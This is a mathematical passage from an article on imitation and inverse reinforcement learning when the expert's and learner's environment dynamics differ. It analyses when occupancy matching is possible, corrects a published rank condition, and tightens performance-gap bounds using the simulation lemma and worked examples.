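Mismatch can even help when the expert is soft-optimal. Suppose $a_1$ always leads to $s_1$ in both environments, but in the expert environment $a_2$ also leads to $s_1$ nine times in ten. The choice of action then matters little to the expert's return, so the expert takes $a_1$ with probability only 0.55 but still reaches $s_1$ with probability 0.955. A learner that copied this policy would earn about 0.10 in its own environment, where $a_2$ always leads to $s_2$. The matching learner takes $a_1$ with probability 0.955 and earns 0.91, more than the 0.762 it would earn without mismatch, so the performance gap is −0.15. The gap can be negative because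 a soft-optimal expert does not earn the highest available return, so a learner may do better by matching an expert from an environment where mistakes matter less.

Matching works in the swapped example only because the expert reached the state it wanted. If the expert instead acts in the learner environment and wrongly believes that the controls are swapped, it still always takes $a_2$ but ends up in $s_2$, so copying and matching both earn −1. Reddy and colleagues propose estimating what the person expected an action to do, then taking the action that actually has that effect. If the estimate is right, the learner takes $a_1$ and earns 1.

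Gangwani and Peng found that copying the expert's policy and matching its states can both fail on a harder task. They trained an expert policy to make Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, walk under normal gravity, then ran the same policy under half gravity. It performed so poorly that they judged direct transfer infeasible. Generative adversarial imitation learning from the expert's states worked under normal gravity but failed under half gravity. One possible obstacle is that the learner cannot make the expert's movements. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) points out that there may be no action that takes the learner from one demonstrated state to the next.

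## When the expert's state visits cannot be reproduced

The learner can always match the expert's state occupancy by following the expert's policy if both act in the same environment, but there may be no policy that matches it if the dynamics differ.

The three-state example shows this if the expert and learner swap roles, with $\gamma$ still $1/2$. The expert's $a_1$ now never leads to the bad state $s_2$ ($\varepsilon=0$), while the learner's does a fifth of the time ($\varepsilon=0.2$). The hard-optimal expert always takes $a_1$, so its occupancies of $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The learner's occupancy of $s_1$ cannot exceed 0.4, even if it always takes $a_1$.

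With this expert, any accident rate above zero rules out an exact match. A soft-optimal expert at $\beta=1$ takes $a_1$ with probability 0.881, so a learner with an accident rate of up to 0.119 can match it by taking $a_1$ more often than the expert does. Other differences between the environments can rule out a match even with a soft-optimal expert. Suppose that in the learner environment $s_1$ leads back to $s_0$ 1% of the time, whatever the action. Any learner that reaches $s_1$ then has an occupancy of $s_0$ above 0.5, so it cannot match either expert.

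### Matching actions as well as states

Matching the expert's state-action occupancy is even harder than matching its state visits, because the learner would have to copy the expert's policy. A state-action occupancy determines the policy in every visited state, as *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) also proves. Viano and colleagues argue that the same policy cannot produce the same state visits under different dynamics, and conclude that matching state-action occupancies is impossible whenever the learner's dynamics differ from the expert's.

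That conclusion is slightly too strong. Writing the flow constraints for both environments with the same occupancy $\rho^E(s,a)$ and subtracting gives

$$\sum_{s',a'}\big[T^L(s\mid s',a')-T^E(s\mid s',a')\big]\,\rho^E(s',a')=0\quad\text{for every state }s.$$

A match is possible exactly when this holds, for example when the dynamics differ only at state-action pairs the expert never visits. In the earlier example, where $a_2$ leads to $s_1$ nine times in ten for the expert but never for the learner, the mismatch is large ($d=1.8$). But a hard-optimal expert never takes $a_2$, so a learner that copies it matches it exactly. A soft-optimal expert takes every action with positive probability in every state it reaches, so the only pairs it never visits are in states it cannot reach.

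Differences in the transition probabilities can also cancel. Suppose the process starts in $x$ or $y$ with equal probability and there is only one action. For the expert, $x$ leads to $u$ and $y$ leads to $v$, while for the learner these destinations are swapped. If $u$ and $v$ are absorbing, all the occupancies agree even though $d=2$. Apart from such special cases, the argument of Viano and colleagues is right.

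Their first reason for using rewards that depend only on the state is that the right action depends on the dynamics. Their second is that a separate reward for every state-action pair would require the learner to match the expert's visits to every pair, and the problem would usually have no solution.

Some methods instead match transitions from one state to the next, but Burnwal and colleagues warn that this may also be impossible. It is impossible in the example with $x$ and $y$, even though the learner there matches both states and actions. Matching states alone is the weakest of the three requirements.

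### The rank condition

Viano and colleagues give a condition for when a policy can match the expert's state occupancy. If $\pi$ matches it in $M^L$, the flow constraints become

$$\rho^E(s)-(1-\gamma)P_0(s)=\gamma\sum_{s',a'}\rho^E(s')\,\pi(a'\mid s')\,T^L(s\mid s',a').$$

The learner knows everything in these equations except $\pi$, so they are linear in $\pi$. The action probabilities in each state must also sum to 1. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, this gives $2|S|$ equations in $|S||A|$ unknowns, written $W\pi=v$. The first $|S|$ rows of $W$ contain $\gamma\rho^E(s')T^L(s\mid s',a')$. Each remaining row has a 1 for every action in one state and 0 elsewhere.

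By Theorem 2 of the paper, a matching policy exists if and only if the matrix $W$ has the same rank as $(W\mid v)$, the matrix formed by adding the column $v$ to $W$. This is the Rouché–Capelli condition for a linear system to have a solution.

The matrix printed in the paper by Viano and colleagues omits $\gamma$, apparently by mistake, since the flow equation in their proof includes it. Without $\gamma$, adding the first $|S|$ equations gives $1=\gamma$, so the test would fail even when the two environments are the same.

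With $\gamma$ restored, the condition still has a problem, as the reversed example shows. (This counterexample is not from the paper.) Let $p$ and $q$ be the learner's probabilities of $a_1$ and $a_2$ in $s_0$. The equation for $s_0$ reads $0=0$. Since the action probabilities in $s_1$ and $s_2$ sum to 1, the other two flow equations are

$$\tfrac12=\tfrac12\left[\tfrac12\cdot0.8\,p+\tfrac12\right],\qquad 0=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\,(0.2\,p+q).$$

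The first gives $p=1.25$ and the second gives $q=-0.25$. They sum to 1, so they satisfy every equation. $W$ and $(W\mid v)$ both have rank 4, so the rank test passes even though no policy matches the expert.

The equations require probabilities to sum to 1 but allow them to be negative, so the rank condition is necessary but not sufficient. It catches some failures, such as when $s_1$ leads back to $s_0$ 1% of the time. The left side of the equation for $s_0$ is then zero and the right side is positive, so the ranks differ. But the condition cannot detect when the learner has more accidents than the expert. For accident rates $\varepsilon_E$ and $\varepsilon_L<1$, the solution is $p=(1-\varepsilon_E)/(1-\varepsilon_L)$, so the condition always holds, even though the learner can match the hard-optimal expert only if $\varepsilon_E\ge\varepsilon_L$.

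Corollary 1 of the paper offers a simpler sufficient condition: there is more than one action and $W$ has full rank, $2|S|$. A short calculation, also not from the paper, shows that $W$ never has full rank. Add up its first $|S|$ rows. Because transition probabilities sum to 1, the entry for the pair $(s',a')$ is

$$\gamma\rho^E(s')\sum_s T^L(s\mid s',a')=\gamma\rho^E(s').$$

Multiplying the normalisation row of each state $s'$ by $\gamma\rho^E(s')$ and adding the results gives the same row. The rows are therefore linearly dependent, and the rank is at most $2|S|-1$. Changing the corollary to require only rank $2|S|-1$ would guarantee a solution to the equations, but the solution could still contain negative probabilities.

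### A correct test

The correct test includes the missing inequalities. It asks whether there are numbers $x(s,a)$ with

$$x(s,a)\ge0,\qquad \sum_a x(s,a)=\rho^E(s),\qquad \gamma\sum_{s',a'}T^L(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')=\rho^E(s)-(1-\gamma)P_0(s)$$

for all states and actions. This is a linear feasibility problem, which any linear programming solver can decide. Any solution is the state-action occupancy of a matching policy.

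Matching the expert's state occupancy in $M^L$ is impossible if and only if some reward on states gives the expert a higher return than the learner can achieve in $M^L$. The state occupancies available to the learner form a closed, bounded and convex set. If the expert's occupancy lies outside this set, a hyperplane separates them, and its coefficients define such a reward. Conversely, if such a reward exists, the learner cannot match the expert's occupancy, because doing so would give the learner the expert's return.

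In the reversed example, the expert earns 1 under the true reward and the learner earns at most 0.6. But the reward under which the expert earns more need not be the true one. Suppose the expert's car sometimes slides into a ditch that the learner's car cannot enter. The learner may still earn more than the expert under the true reward, but it can't match the expert's visits to the ditch. A reward of 1 in the ditch and 0 elsewhere proves this, because the expert earns more than 0 on average and the learner always earns 0.

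### What the algorithm does without a match

When no policy matches, nothing stops the dual function $g(\theta)$, the upper bound on the entropy of matching policies, from falling forever. Multiplying a separating reward by larger and larger numbers drives $g$ to minus infinity, so the dual problem has no finite optimum. In the reversed example, with $D=\theta(s_1)-\theta(s_2)$,

$$g(D)=\log2-D+\log\big(1+e^{0.8D}\big),$$

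which is close to $\log2-0.2D$ for large $D$. The table shows gradient descent from zero with step size 1.

| Updates | Reward difference $D$ | Learner's probability of $a_1$ | Learner's occupancy of $s_1$ | Dual function $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.723 | 0.289 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 3.78 | 0.954 | 0.381 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 5.98 | 0.992 | 0.397 | −0.50 |
| 100 | 42.0 | 1.000 | 0.400 | −7.71 |

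Causal entropy cannot be negative, so a negative value of $g$ proves that no policy matches the expert. Here this happens after five updates.

The rewards diverge, but the policy converges. *Gradient descent for unbounded convex functions on Hadamard manifolds* (Hirai and Sakabe, 2024) proves that when gradient descent with a small enough step size is run on a smooth convex function with no lower bound, the gradient converges to the shortest vector in the closure of the set of possible gradients. The gradient of the dual is proportional to the difference between the learner's and the expert's occupancies, so the learner's occupancy approaches the achievable occupancy closest to the expert's in Euclidean distance.

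Sakabe (2026), in *Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient for Unbounded Convex Functions Finds the Minimum-Norm Point*, adds convergence rates. When the shortest vector is itself in the domain of the function's convex conjugate, as it is here, the squared error in the gradient shrinks at least as fast as $1/k$ after $k$ updates. The parameters drift at a nearly constant speed, which in the example makes $D$ grow by about 0.4 per update. $D$ grows only logarithmically when a deterministic expert can be matched in the limit.

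Sakabe also gives a test for unboundedness. When the test is applied to the dual, the number of updates sufficient to guarantee detection grows as the inverse square of the distance between the expert's occupancy and the nearest achievable one, so detection can take a long time when that distance is small. These results are for plain gradient descent and Nesterov's accelerated version. Viano and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size separately for each parameter, so the results do not directly cover their implementation.

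In the reversed example, the failure to match does no harm. The learner approaches the policy that always takes $a_1$, which is the best available and earns 0.6. A learner without mismatch would also earn 0.6, so the performance gap is zero in the limit. The formula that equates the gap with the difference between the best returns in the two environments would give −0.4, but it does not apply here because it assumes an exact match.

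The nearest occupancy can also earn much less reward than the learner could achieve. Suppose the expert always ends in a state with reward 1 that the learner cannot reach. One of the learner's actions leads to a state with reward 0.9, and the other leads with equal probability to one of four states with reward 0. All these states are absorbing. Spreading visits over many states reduces the Euclidean distance to the expert's occupancy, so the nearest occupancy belongs to a learner that takes the first action only a fifth of the time. After the choice, this learner averages a reward of 0.18 per step, whereas always taking the first action would give it 0.9.

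### Approximate matching

It is therefore better to choose the measure of closeness deliberately than to let the optimiser determine it. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes imitation as minimising a discrepancy between the learner's and the expert's occupancies, and calls the choice of discrepancy central. Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which depends only on how much the two distributions overlap. In the example with the unreachable goal, this divergence would be the same for both actions. Optimal transport instead measures how far probability must move between states, using distances the designer chooses. If the designer sets a short distance between the expert's goal and the state with reward 0.9, the learner will prefer that state.

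One can also limit the rewards. If every $\theta(s)$ must lie between $-B$ and $B$, the dual has a finite optimum, and the learner solves

$$\max_\pi\; H(\pi)-\frac{B}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\left|\rho_{M^L}^\pi(s)-\rho^E(s)\right|.$$

The penalty appears because the worst reward for the learner is $B$ in states it visits too rarely and $-B$ in states it visits too often. A solution always exists, even when an exact match does not. In the reversed example with $B=2$, the learner takes $a_1$ with probability 0.961 and earns 0.537 out of a maximum of 0.6.

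This penalty would not help with the unreachable goal, because both actions give the same sum of absolute differences. A class of reward functions that permits any reward up to $B$ contains no information about which states are alike. If the reward instead depends on a few features that the goal and the state with reward 0.9 share, the learner can match the expert's features by choosing the good action.

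*Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* also relies on similarity between states. When the learner cannot reach the expert's next state in one step, the method uses a reachable state close to it. It trains an intermediate policy, called the advisor, to stand in for the expert in the learner's environment, and the learner then matches the advisor's state-action occupancy. An exact match is possible again because the advisor acts under the learner's dynamics.

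## How much return a difference in dynamics can cost

With a hard-optimal expert and exact matching, the performance gap equals the difference between the best returns available in the two environments. Theorem 1 of Viano and colleagues bounds the gap by the distance $d$ between the dynamics:

$$\left|V_{M^L}^{\pi_1}-V_{M^L}^{\pi_2}\right|\le\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d.$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the policy learned without mismatch, $\pi_2$ is the policy learned with mismatch, and $|R|_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the true reward in any state.

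### From two learners to two optimal values

The proof inserts the returns of the two experts between those of the two learners:

$$V_{M^L}^{\pi_1}-V_{M^L}^{\pi_2}=\big[V_{M^L}^{\pi_1}-V_{M^L}^{\pi^*_L}\big]+\big[V_{M^L}^{\pi^*_L}-V_{M^E}^{\pi^*_E}\big]+\big[V_{M^E}^{\pi^*_E}-V_{M^L}^{\pi_2}\big].$$

By the triangle inequality, the gap is at most the sum of the absolute values of the three brackets. The first and third are zero because each learner matches its expert's state visits and so earns the same return, which leaves only the middle bracket.

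This guarantee does not depend on entropy, so it also holds for any other rule for choosing among matching policies, even one that picks the least random policy.

The middle bracket compares different policies in different environments, but optimality lets us reduce it to one policy. Suppose the learner environment has the higher optimal return. The policy $\pi^*_L$ can also run in the expert environment, where it cannot beat $\pi^*_E$. Therefore

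$$V_{M^L}^{\pi^*_L}-V_{M^E}^{\pi^*_E}\le V_{M^L}^{\pi^*_L}-V_{M^E}^{\pi^*_L}.$$

If the expert environment has the higher optimal return, the same argument works with $\pi^*_E$. Viano and colleagues instead take this step from a theorem in *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs* (2020), which compares optimal values through the Bellman optimality equations and gives the same bound.

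### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, a standard result, bounds how much a single policy's return can change when the dynamics change. Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to analyse exploration.

Fix a policy $\pi$, and let $V_L(s)$ and $V_E(s)$ be its returns from state $s$ in the two environments. Each satisfies $V(s)=R(s)+\gamma\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$ with its own dynamics. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the reward and gives

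$$V_L(s)-V_E(s)=\gamma\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}\Big(\big[T^L-T^E\big](s'\mid s,a)\,V_L(s')+T^E(s'\mid s,a)\big[V_L(s')-V_E(s')\big]\Big).$$

The first term is the effect of a single step under the wrong dynamics. The second is the original difference again, one step later in the expert environment. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly adds up the single-step effects along the policy's path:

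$$V_{M^L}^\pi-V_{M^E}^\pi=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_{M^E}^\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}\big[T^L-T^E\big](s'\mid s,a)\,V_L(s').$$

This is exact. Jamieson, in a lecture for a course on statistical reinforcement learning, states the same identity in matrix form for action values. To turn it into a bound, note that $V_L$ is at most $|R|_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value, so the inner sum is at most $d\,|R|_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The occupancies sum to 1, which gives

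$$\left|V_{M^L}^\pi-V_{M^E}^\pi\right|\le\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d$$

and completes the proof of Theorem 1. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the number of steps at which the dynamics can differ, and the other from how long the consequences of each difference can last.

We can tighten the bound by replacing $|R|_{\max}$ with $h$, half the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. The differences $T^L-T^E$ sum to zero over next states, so subtracting a constant from $V_L$ changes nothing, and subtracting the midpoint of its range gives $h$ in place of $|R|_{\max}$. Adding 1,000 to every reward can inflate $|R|_{\max}$, but it changes neither $h$ nor the performance gap. The bound stays the same for rewards between −1 and 1, but it halves for rewards between −100 and 0, where $|R|_{\max}$ is 100 and $h$ is 50.

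In the three-state example with $\gamma=1/2$, $d=0.4$ and rewards of 0, 1 and −1, the bound is $2\times0.4=0.8$, but the actual gap is 0.4. The exact identity explains the factor of two. The dynamics differ only at action $a_1$ in $s_0$, where the policy spends half of its discounted time. If we replace the largest difference, 0.4, with the average difference along the policy's path, 0.2, the bound equals the actual gap.

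### What the proof assumes

Exact matching removed two of the three brackets. If the state occupancies of $\pi_2$ and the expert differ by an L1 distance of $m$, the third bracket can be as large as $|R|_{\max}m/(1-\gamma)$, and we must add this to the bound. The occupancies can differ because no policy in the learner environment reproduces the expert's visits, or because the learner has only a finite sample of them. Viano and colleagues note that their results extend to estimated occupancies through standard concentration inequalities.

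The true reward must also depend only on the state, and the features that the learner matches must be able to represent it. Otherwise a tiny difference in dynamics can greatly reduce the return. Suppose an agent chooses once among three outcomes, with a single feature of 0, 1 and 2 and true rewards of 0, 1 and 1. In the learner environment, the action for the middle outcome very rarely fails and produces the first outcome instead. A hard-optimal expert there always chooses the third outcome, so its average feature is 2, and a learner that matches it must do the same and gets a reward of 1. In the expert environment, the action for the third outcome is the one that very rarely fails, so the expert chooses the middle outcome. Its average feature is 1, and the most random way to match that is to choose almost uniformly, which gets an average reward of about 2/3. The learner's return is therefore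 about 1/3 lower with the second expert than with the first, however rare the failures are. This can't happen with one indicator feature per state, which is the setting of Theorem 1.

Finally, the expert must be optimal in its own environment. Suppose that it falls short of the best return by $u_L$ when it acts in the learner environment and by $u_E$ when it acts in the expert environment. With exact matching, the gap is then

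$$G=\big(V_{M^L}^{\pi^*_L}-V_{M^E}^{\pi^*_E}\big)+u_E-u_L,$$

so its absolute value can exceed the bound by at most the larger of the two shortfalls.

### Is the bound tight?

Viano and colleagues call their bound tight and support this with the three-state example, where the gap is $\gamma d/(1-\gamma)$. This gap is proportional to $d$, as the bound is, but smaller by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 when $\gamma=1/2$ and 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. The example shows that a bound must grow at least linearly in $d$ when $d$ is small, but not that the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is necessary.

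The second factor is missing because the dynamics matter only once, at the first step. In a harder case, the agent faces the risk at every step. It starts in a good state with reward 1 and can hold on or jump. Jumping always leads to a bad absorbing state with reward −1. Holding on always keeps the agent in the good state in the learner's environment, but in the expert's environment it leads to the bad state with probability $p$ each time. The dynamics differ by $d=2p$.

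The hard-optimal expert always holds on, and eventually falls. A learner without mismatch also holds on, stays in the good state forever and earns $1/(1-\gamma)$. A learner with mismatch sees an expert that ends up in the bad state, so it jumps with probability $p$ at each step to reproduce the falls. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=0.01$, the expert's return $V$ satisfies

$$V=1+0.9\,\big[0.99\,V+0.01\times(-10)\big],$$

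which gives $V\approx8.35$. The learner without mismatch earns 10, so the gap is about 1.65. Theorem 1 gives 1.8.

In general, the gap in this example is

$$G=\frac{\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma+\gamma d/2\right)},$$

and its ratio to the bound approaches 1 as $d$ goes to zero. Theorem 1 is therefore tight for small differences in dynamics, including the constant and both factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$. But for a fixed $d$, it becomes very loose as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The table keeps $d=0.02$, and the last column shows the difference in return between holding on forever and jumping at once, which no gap in this example can exceed.

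| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Gap, single risk (three-state example) | Gap, repeated risk | Bound of Theorem 1 | Largest possible gap, repeated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0396 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.65 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 99.5 | 198 | 198 |
| 0.999 | 19.98 | 1,818 | 19,980 | 1,998 |

The repeated-risk example adapts one from *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024), which compares a single policy in two environments, with rewards of 1 and 0. The paper also explains that the usual lemma is loose because its recursion counts additional probability as misplaced at every step, and over a long horizon the total exceeds 1.

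Their proof tracks the overlap of the two state distributions instead. After one step the overlap is at least $1-d/2$, and each further step retains at least this fraction of it, so after $t$ steps it is at least $(1-d/2)^t$. The overlapping part earns the same reward in both environments, and the rest can earn at most $2h$ more in one than in the other. Summing over time gives

$$\left|V_{M^L}^\pi-V_{M^E}^\pi\right|\le2h\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac d2\right)^t\right]=\frac{\gamma\,h\,d}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma+\gamma d/2\right)}.$$

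This bound can replace the last step of the proof of Theorem 1. The repeated-risk example attains it, so no better bound in terms of $\gamma$, $d$ and $h$ is possible for a hard-optimal expert. In the three-state example, the bound gives 0.67 instead of 0.8.

The improvement matters because experiments often use discount factors close to 1. Viano and colleagues use $\gamma=0.99$ in their grid experiments, and the rewards in their first grid are −100, −1 and 0. If the expert's rate of random jumps is 0.05 higher than the learner's, $d$ is nearly 0.1. Theorem 1 then allows a gap of almost 100,000, although no two returns can differ by more than 10,000. The bound based on overlap gives about 8,300. The returns they plot for this grid are roughly between −300 and −150, so even the best possible worst-case bound is little help in predicting the loss in a particular task.

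In the experiments, the loss also depended on which environment was noisier. The standard learner's return fell about linearly with the difference in noise when the expert's environment was noisier than the learner's, but performance generally remained good when the expert's was less noisy. A bound that depends only on $d$ cannot capture this asymmetry, because $d$ is the same in both directions. The expert has extra accidents for the learner to copy only when the expert's environment is the noisier one.

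### Soft-optimal experts

Now suppose the expert is soft-optimal at temperature $\beta$ in whichever environment it acts. Matching still removes the first and third brackets, so the gap is the difference between the plain returns of two soft-optimal policies, each in its own environment.

The step that reduced two policies to one no longer works, because it assumed that the expert has the highest return in its own environment, and a soft-optimal expert may not. In the three-state example, the learner environment's soft-optimal policy would get a higher return in the expert environment than the expert does. We could compare entropy-regularised returns as before, since each policy maximises that quantity in its own environment, but they include a bonus for randomness that the performance gap does not include.

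One way around this is to treat softness as a shortfall from the optimum. A soft-optimal policy loses at most $\beta\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$ of plain return, so

$$|G|\le\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d+\frac{\beta\log|A|}{1-\gamma}.$$

This simple bound is not in the paper by Viano and colleagues. It shows that the guarantee of Theorem 1 almost holds when the expert is almost hard-optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound of similar form for learning without mismatch, in which the loss is at most an entropy term proportional to $\beta$ plus an estimation-error term. They suggest lowering the temperature in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, so that the entropy term falls as fast as the estimation error.

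In the example, the shortfalls are $u_E=0.269$ and $u_L=0.238$, so the gap is $0.4+0.269-0.238\approx0.43$. The soft expert's gap is close to the hard expert's because the two shortfalls almost cancel. The simple bound does not account for this cancellation, so it stays positive even when the dynamics are identical. To show that the gap vanishes as $d$ goes to zero, we need to know how much a soft-optimal policy changes when the dynamics change.

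### How far a soft-optimal policy moves

Lemma 1 of Viano and colleagues answers this for $\beta=1$. Let $\pi$ and $\pi'$ be soft-optimal for the same reward under dynamics $T$ and $T'$ that differ by at most $d$. Measure the distance between the policies by

$$D=\max_s\sum_a\left|\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\right|,$$

which is at most 2. The lemma states that

$$D\le2\min\left\{\frac{\kappa\sqrt d}{1-\gamma},\;\frac{\kappa^2d}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right\},\qquad\kappa^2=\gamma\max\{R_{\max}+\log|A|,\,-R_{\min}-\log|A|\},$$

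where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards.

The first half of the proof bounds the change in the soft action values. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between $Q'(s,a)$ and $Q(s,a)$. The log-sum-exp never magnifies differences, so the state values $V'$ and $V$ also differ by at most $\delta$. From the soft Bellman equations,

$$Q'(s,a)-Q(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}T'(s'\mid s,a)\big[V'(s')-V(s')\big]+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[T'-T\big](s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

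The first sum contributes at most $\gamma\delta$ and the second at most $\gamma d\max_s|V(s)|$. Hence

$$\delta\le\frac{\gamma d}{1-\gamma}\max_s|V(s)|.$$

An agent collects at most $R_{\max}+\log|A|$ in reward plus entropy at each step, and a uniformly random agent collects at least $R_{\min}+\log|A|$. The soft values therefore lie between these two amounts divided by $1-\gamma$, and $\delta\le\kappa^2d/(1-\gamma)^2$.

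The second half turns a change in values into a change in policy. Since $\log\pi=Q-V$, the log-probabilities of an action differ by $(Q'-Q)-(V'-V)$. Multiply this by $\pi'-\pi$ and sum over actions. The state values drop out because both policies sum to 1, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi')=\sum_a(\pi'-\pi)(Q'-Q)\le\delta\,\|\pi'-\pi\|_1.$$

By Pinsker's inequality, each divergence on the left is at least $\|\pi'-\pi\|_1^2/2$. Therefore $\|\pi'-\pi\|_1^2\le\delta\,\|\pi'-\pi\|_1$, and so $D\le\delta$.

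This gives half the linear bound in the lemma, which is looser because Viano and colleagues bound only one of the two divergences. They get the version with $\sqrt d$ by replacing $\|\pi'-\pi\|_1$ on the right-hand side with its largest possible value, 2, before taking the square root.

The lemma's square-root bound is never useful. Let $x=\kappa\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)$, so the lemma becomes $D\le2\min\{x,x^2\}$. If $x<1$, the bound $2x^2$, which is linear in $d$, is smaller. If $x\ge1$, both bounds are at least 2, which $D$ can't exceed anyway. So the distance between the policies grows at most linearly with the distance between the dynamics, and the $\sqrt d$ in later results is an artefact of the proof.

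The logarithm in $\kappa$ is also unnecessary if every state has the same number of actions. As in the simulation lemma, we can subtract the midpoint of the soft values before multiplying by $T'-T$. The values span at most $2h/(1-\gamma)$, which gives

$$D\le\delta\le\frac{\gamma\,h\,d}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In the three-state example, Lemma 1 gives an upper bound of 2.33 on a distance that can be at most 2, while this version gives a bound of 0.8. The probabilities of $a_1$ in $s_0$ are 0.881 and 0.832, so the true distance is 0.098.

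### The bound for a soft-optimal expert

Let $\pi_L^{\text{soft}}$ and $\pi_E^{\text{soft}}$ be the soft-optimal policies of the two environments for the true reward. Viano and colleagues change the environment first and the policy second:

$$V_{M^L}^{\pi_L^{\text{soft}}}-V_{M^E}^{\pi_E^{\text{soft}}}=\big[V_{M^L}^{\pi_L^{\text{soft}}}-V_{M^E}^{\pi_L^{\text{soft}}}\big]+\big[V_{M^E}^{\pi_L^{\text{soft}}}-V_{M^E}^{\pi_E^{\text{soft}}}\big].$$

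The simulation lemma bounds the first bracket by the same amount as in Theorem 1. It also bounds the second. When the reward depends only on the state, changing the policy is like changing the dynamics, because it shifts the next-state distribution by at most $D$. The second bracket is therefore at most $\gamma|R|_{\max}D/(1-\gamma)^2$. Viano and colleagues use a slightly weaker version without the factor $\gamma$. Combined with the square-root part of Lemma 1, it gives their bound:

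$$|G|\le\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d+\frac{2\kappa\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt d.$$

With the linear part of the lemma, the second term is $2\kappa^2|R|_{\max}d/(1-\gamma)^4$ instead. With the sharper bound on $D$, the factor $\gamma$ restored, and $h$ in place of $|R|_{\max}$, it is $\gamma^2h^2d/(1-\gamma)^4$.

The table compares these bounds in the three-state example at $\beta=1$. Returns in this example are between −1 and 1, so no gap can exceed 2. The second column is for an accident rate of 0.2 in the expert environment, and the third is for a rate of 0.01.

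| Soft-optimal expert, $\beta=1$ | $d=0.4$ | $d=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| Actual performance gap | 0.43 | 0.022 |
| Viano and colleagues, term in $\sqrt d$ | 10.1 | 2.12 |
| Same argument, term linear in $d$ | 11.6 | 0.58 |
| Linear term with the sharper constants | 2.4 | 0.12 |
| Theorem 1 plus the cost of softness | 2.19 | 1.43 |

At $d=0.4$, none of the bounds is tighter than the limit already set by the range of returns. At $d=0.02$, the linear bounds are tighter than that limit, but the published bound still is not.

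Lowering the temperature raises the published bound but lowers the bound that adds the return lost to softness to Theorem 1. To apply Lemma 1 at another temperature, we divide the rewards in $\kappa$ by $\beta$, because a soft-optimal policy depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature. A colder policy changes more in response to small changes in value, so the bound from Lemma 1 grows as the expert approaches hard-optimality. At $\beta=0.25$ and $d=0.4$, the published bound rises from 10.1 to 16.3, although the actual gap falls from 0.43 to 0.40. The bound based on Theorem 1 falls to 1.15. It is better for a cold expert, while the linear bounds are better for a small difference in dynamics. Viano and colleagues also use Lemma 1 to bound the loss from reward transfer, where the same sensitivity matters.

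### When the learner trains in a learned model

Viano and colleagues suggest that a learner could also build a simulator of the expert's environment, match the expert inside it, and use Theorem 1 to determine how accurate the simulator must be. But the theorem applies to the learner's return in the environment where it trains, which here is the simulator, and its return in the real environment is what matters.

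The same number is right for a different reason. If the learner matches the expert exactly in the simulator, its simulated return equals the expert's real return. Moving the learned policy to the real environment then changes its return by at most the amount in the simulation lemma. The argument relies on exact matching and a state-only reward, but the expert doesn't have to be optimal. To guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of $|R|_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ at $\gamma=0.99$, the simulator's $d$ must be about 0.001 or less.

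Planning in a wrong simulator with a known reward has a weaker guarantee. Lobel and Parr show that a policy that is optimal in the simulator can lose up to twice the simulation error. The error counts twice because returns must be compared across the two environments for both that policy and the truly optimal one. In matching, the demonstrations come from the real environment, so only the learner's policy needs this comparison.

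The largest error anywhere is a demanding measure of a learned model. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the lemma that uses the average error on the training data, with an extra term for the difference between the policy under evaluation and the one that collected the data. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, average instead over the states and actions that the learner visits in the real environment. In the notation used here, with $\pi$ the learned policy and $M$ and $\hat M$ the real and simulated environments, their bound is

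$$V_M^{\pi^E}-V_M^{\pi}\le\frac{|R|_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\big\|\rho_M^{\pi^E}-\rho_{\hat M}^{\pi}\big\|_1+\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\rho_M^\pi}\Big[\big\|T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1\Big].$$

The first term is the cost of inexact matching in the simulator, and the second is the cost of the simulator's errors.

In the earlier simulator example, the learner earned 0.28 in reality and the expert 0.6, a loss of 0.32. The worst-case bound on this loss is 0.8. The bound of Chen and colleagues uses the average error instead. The learner takes $a_1$ in $s_0$ for only 40% of its discounted time, so the average error is $0.4\times0.4=0.16$ and the bound is 0.32, exactly equal to the loss.

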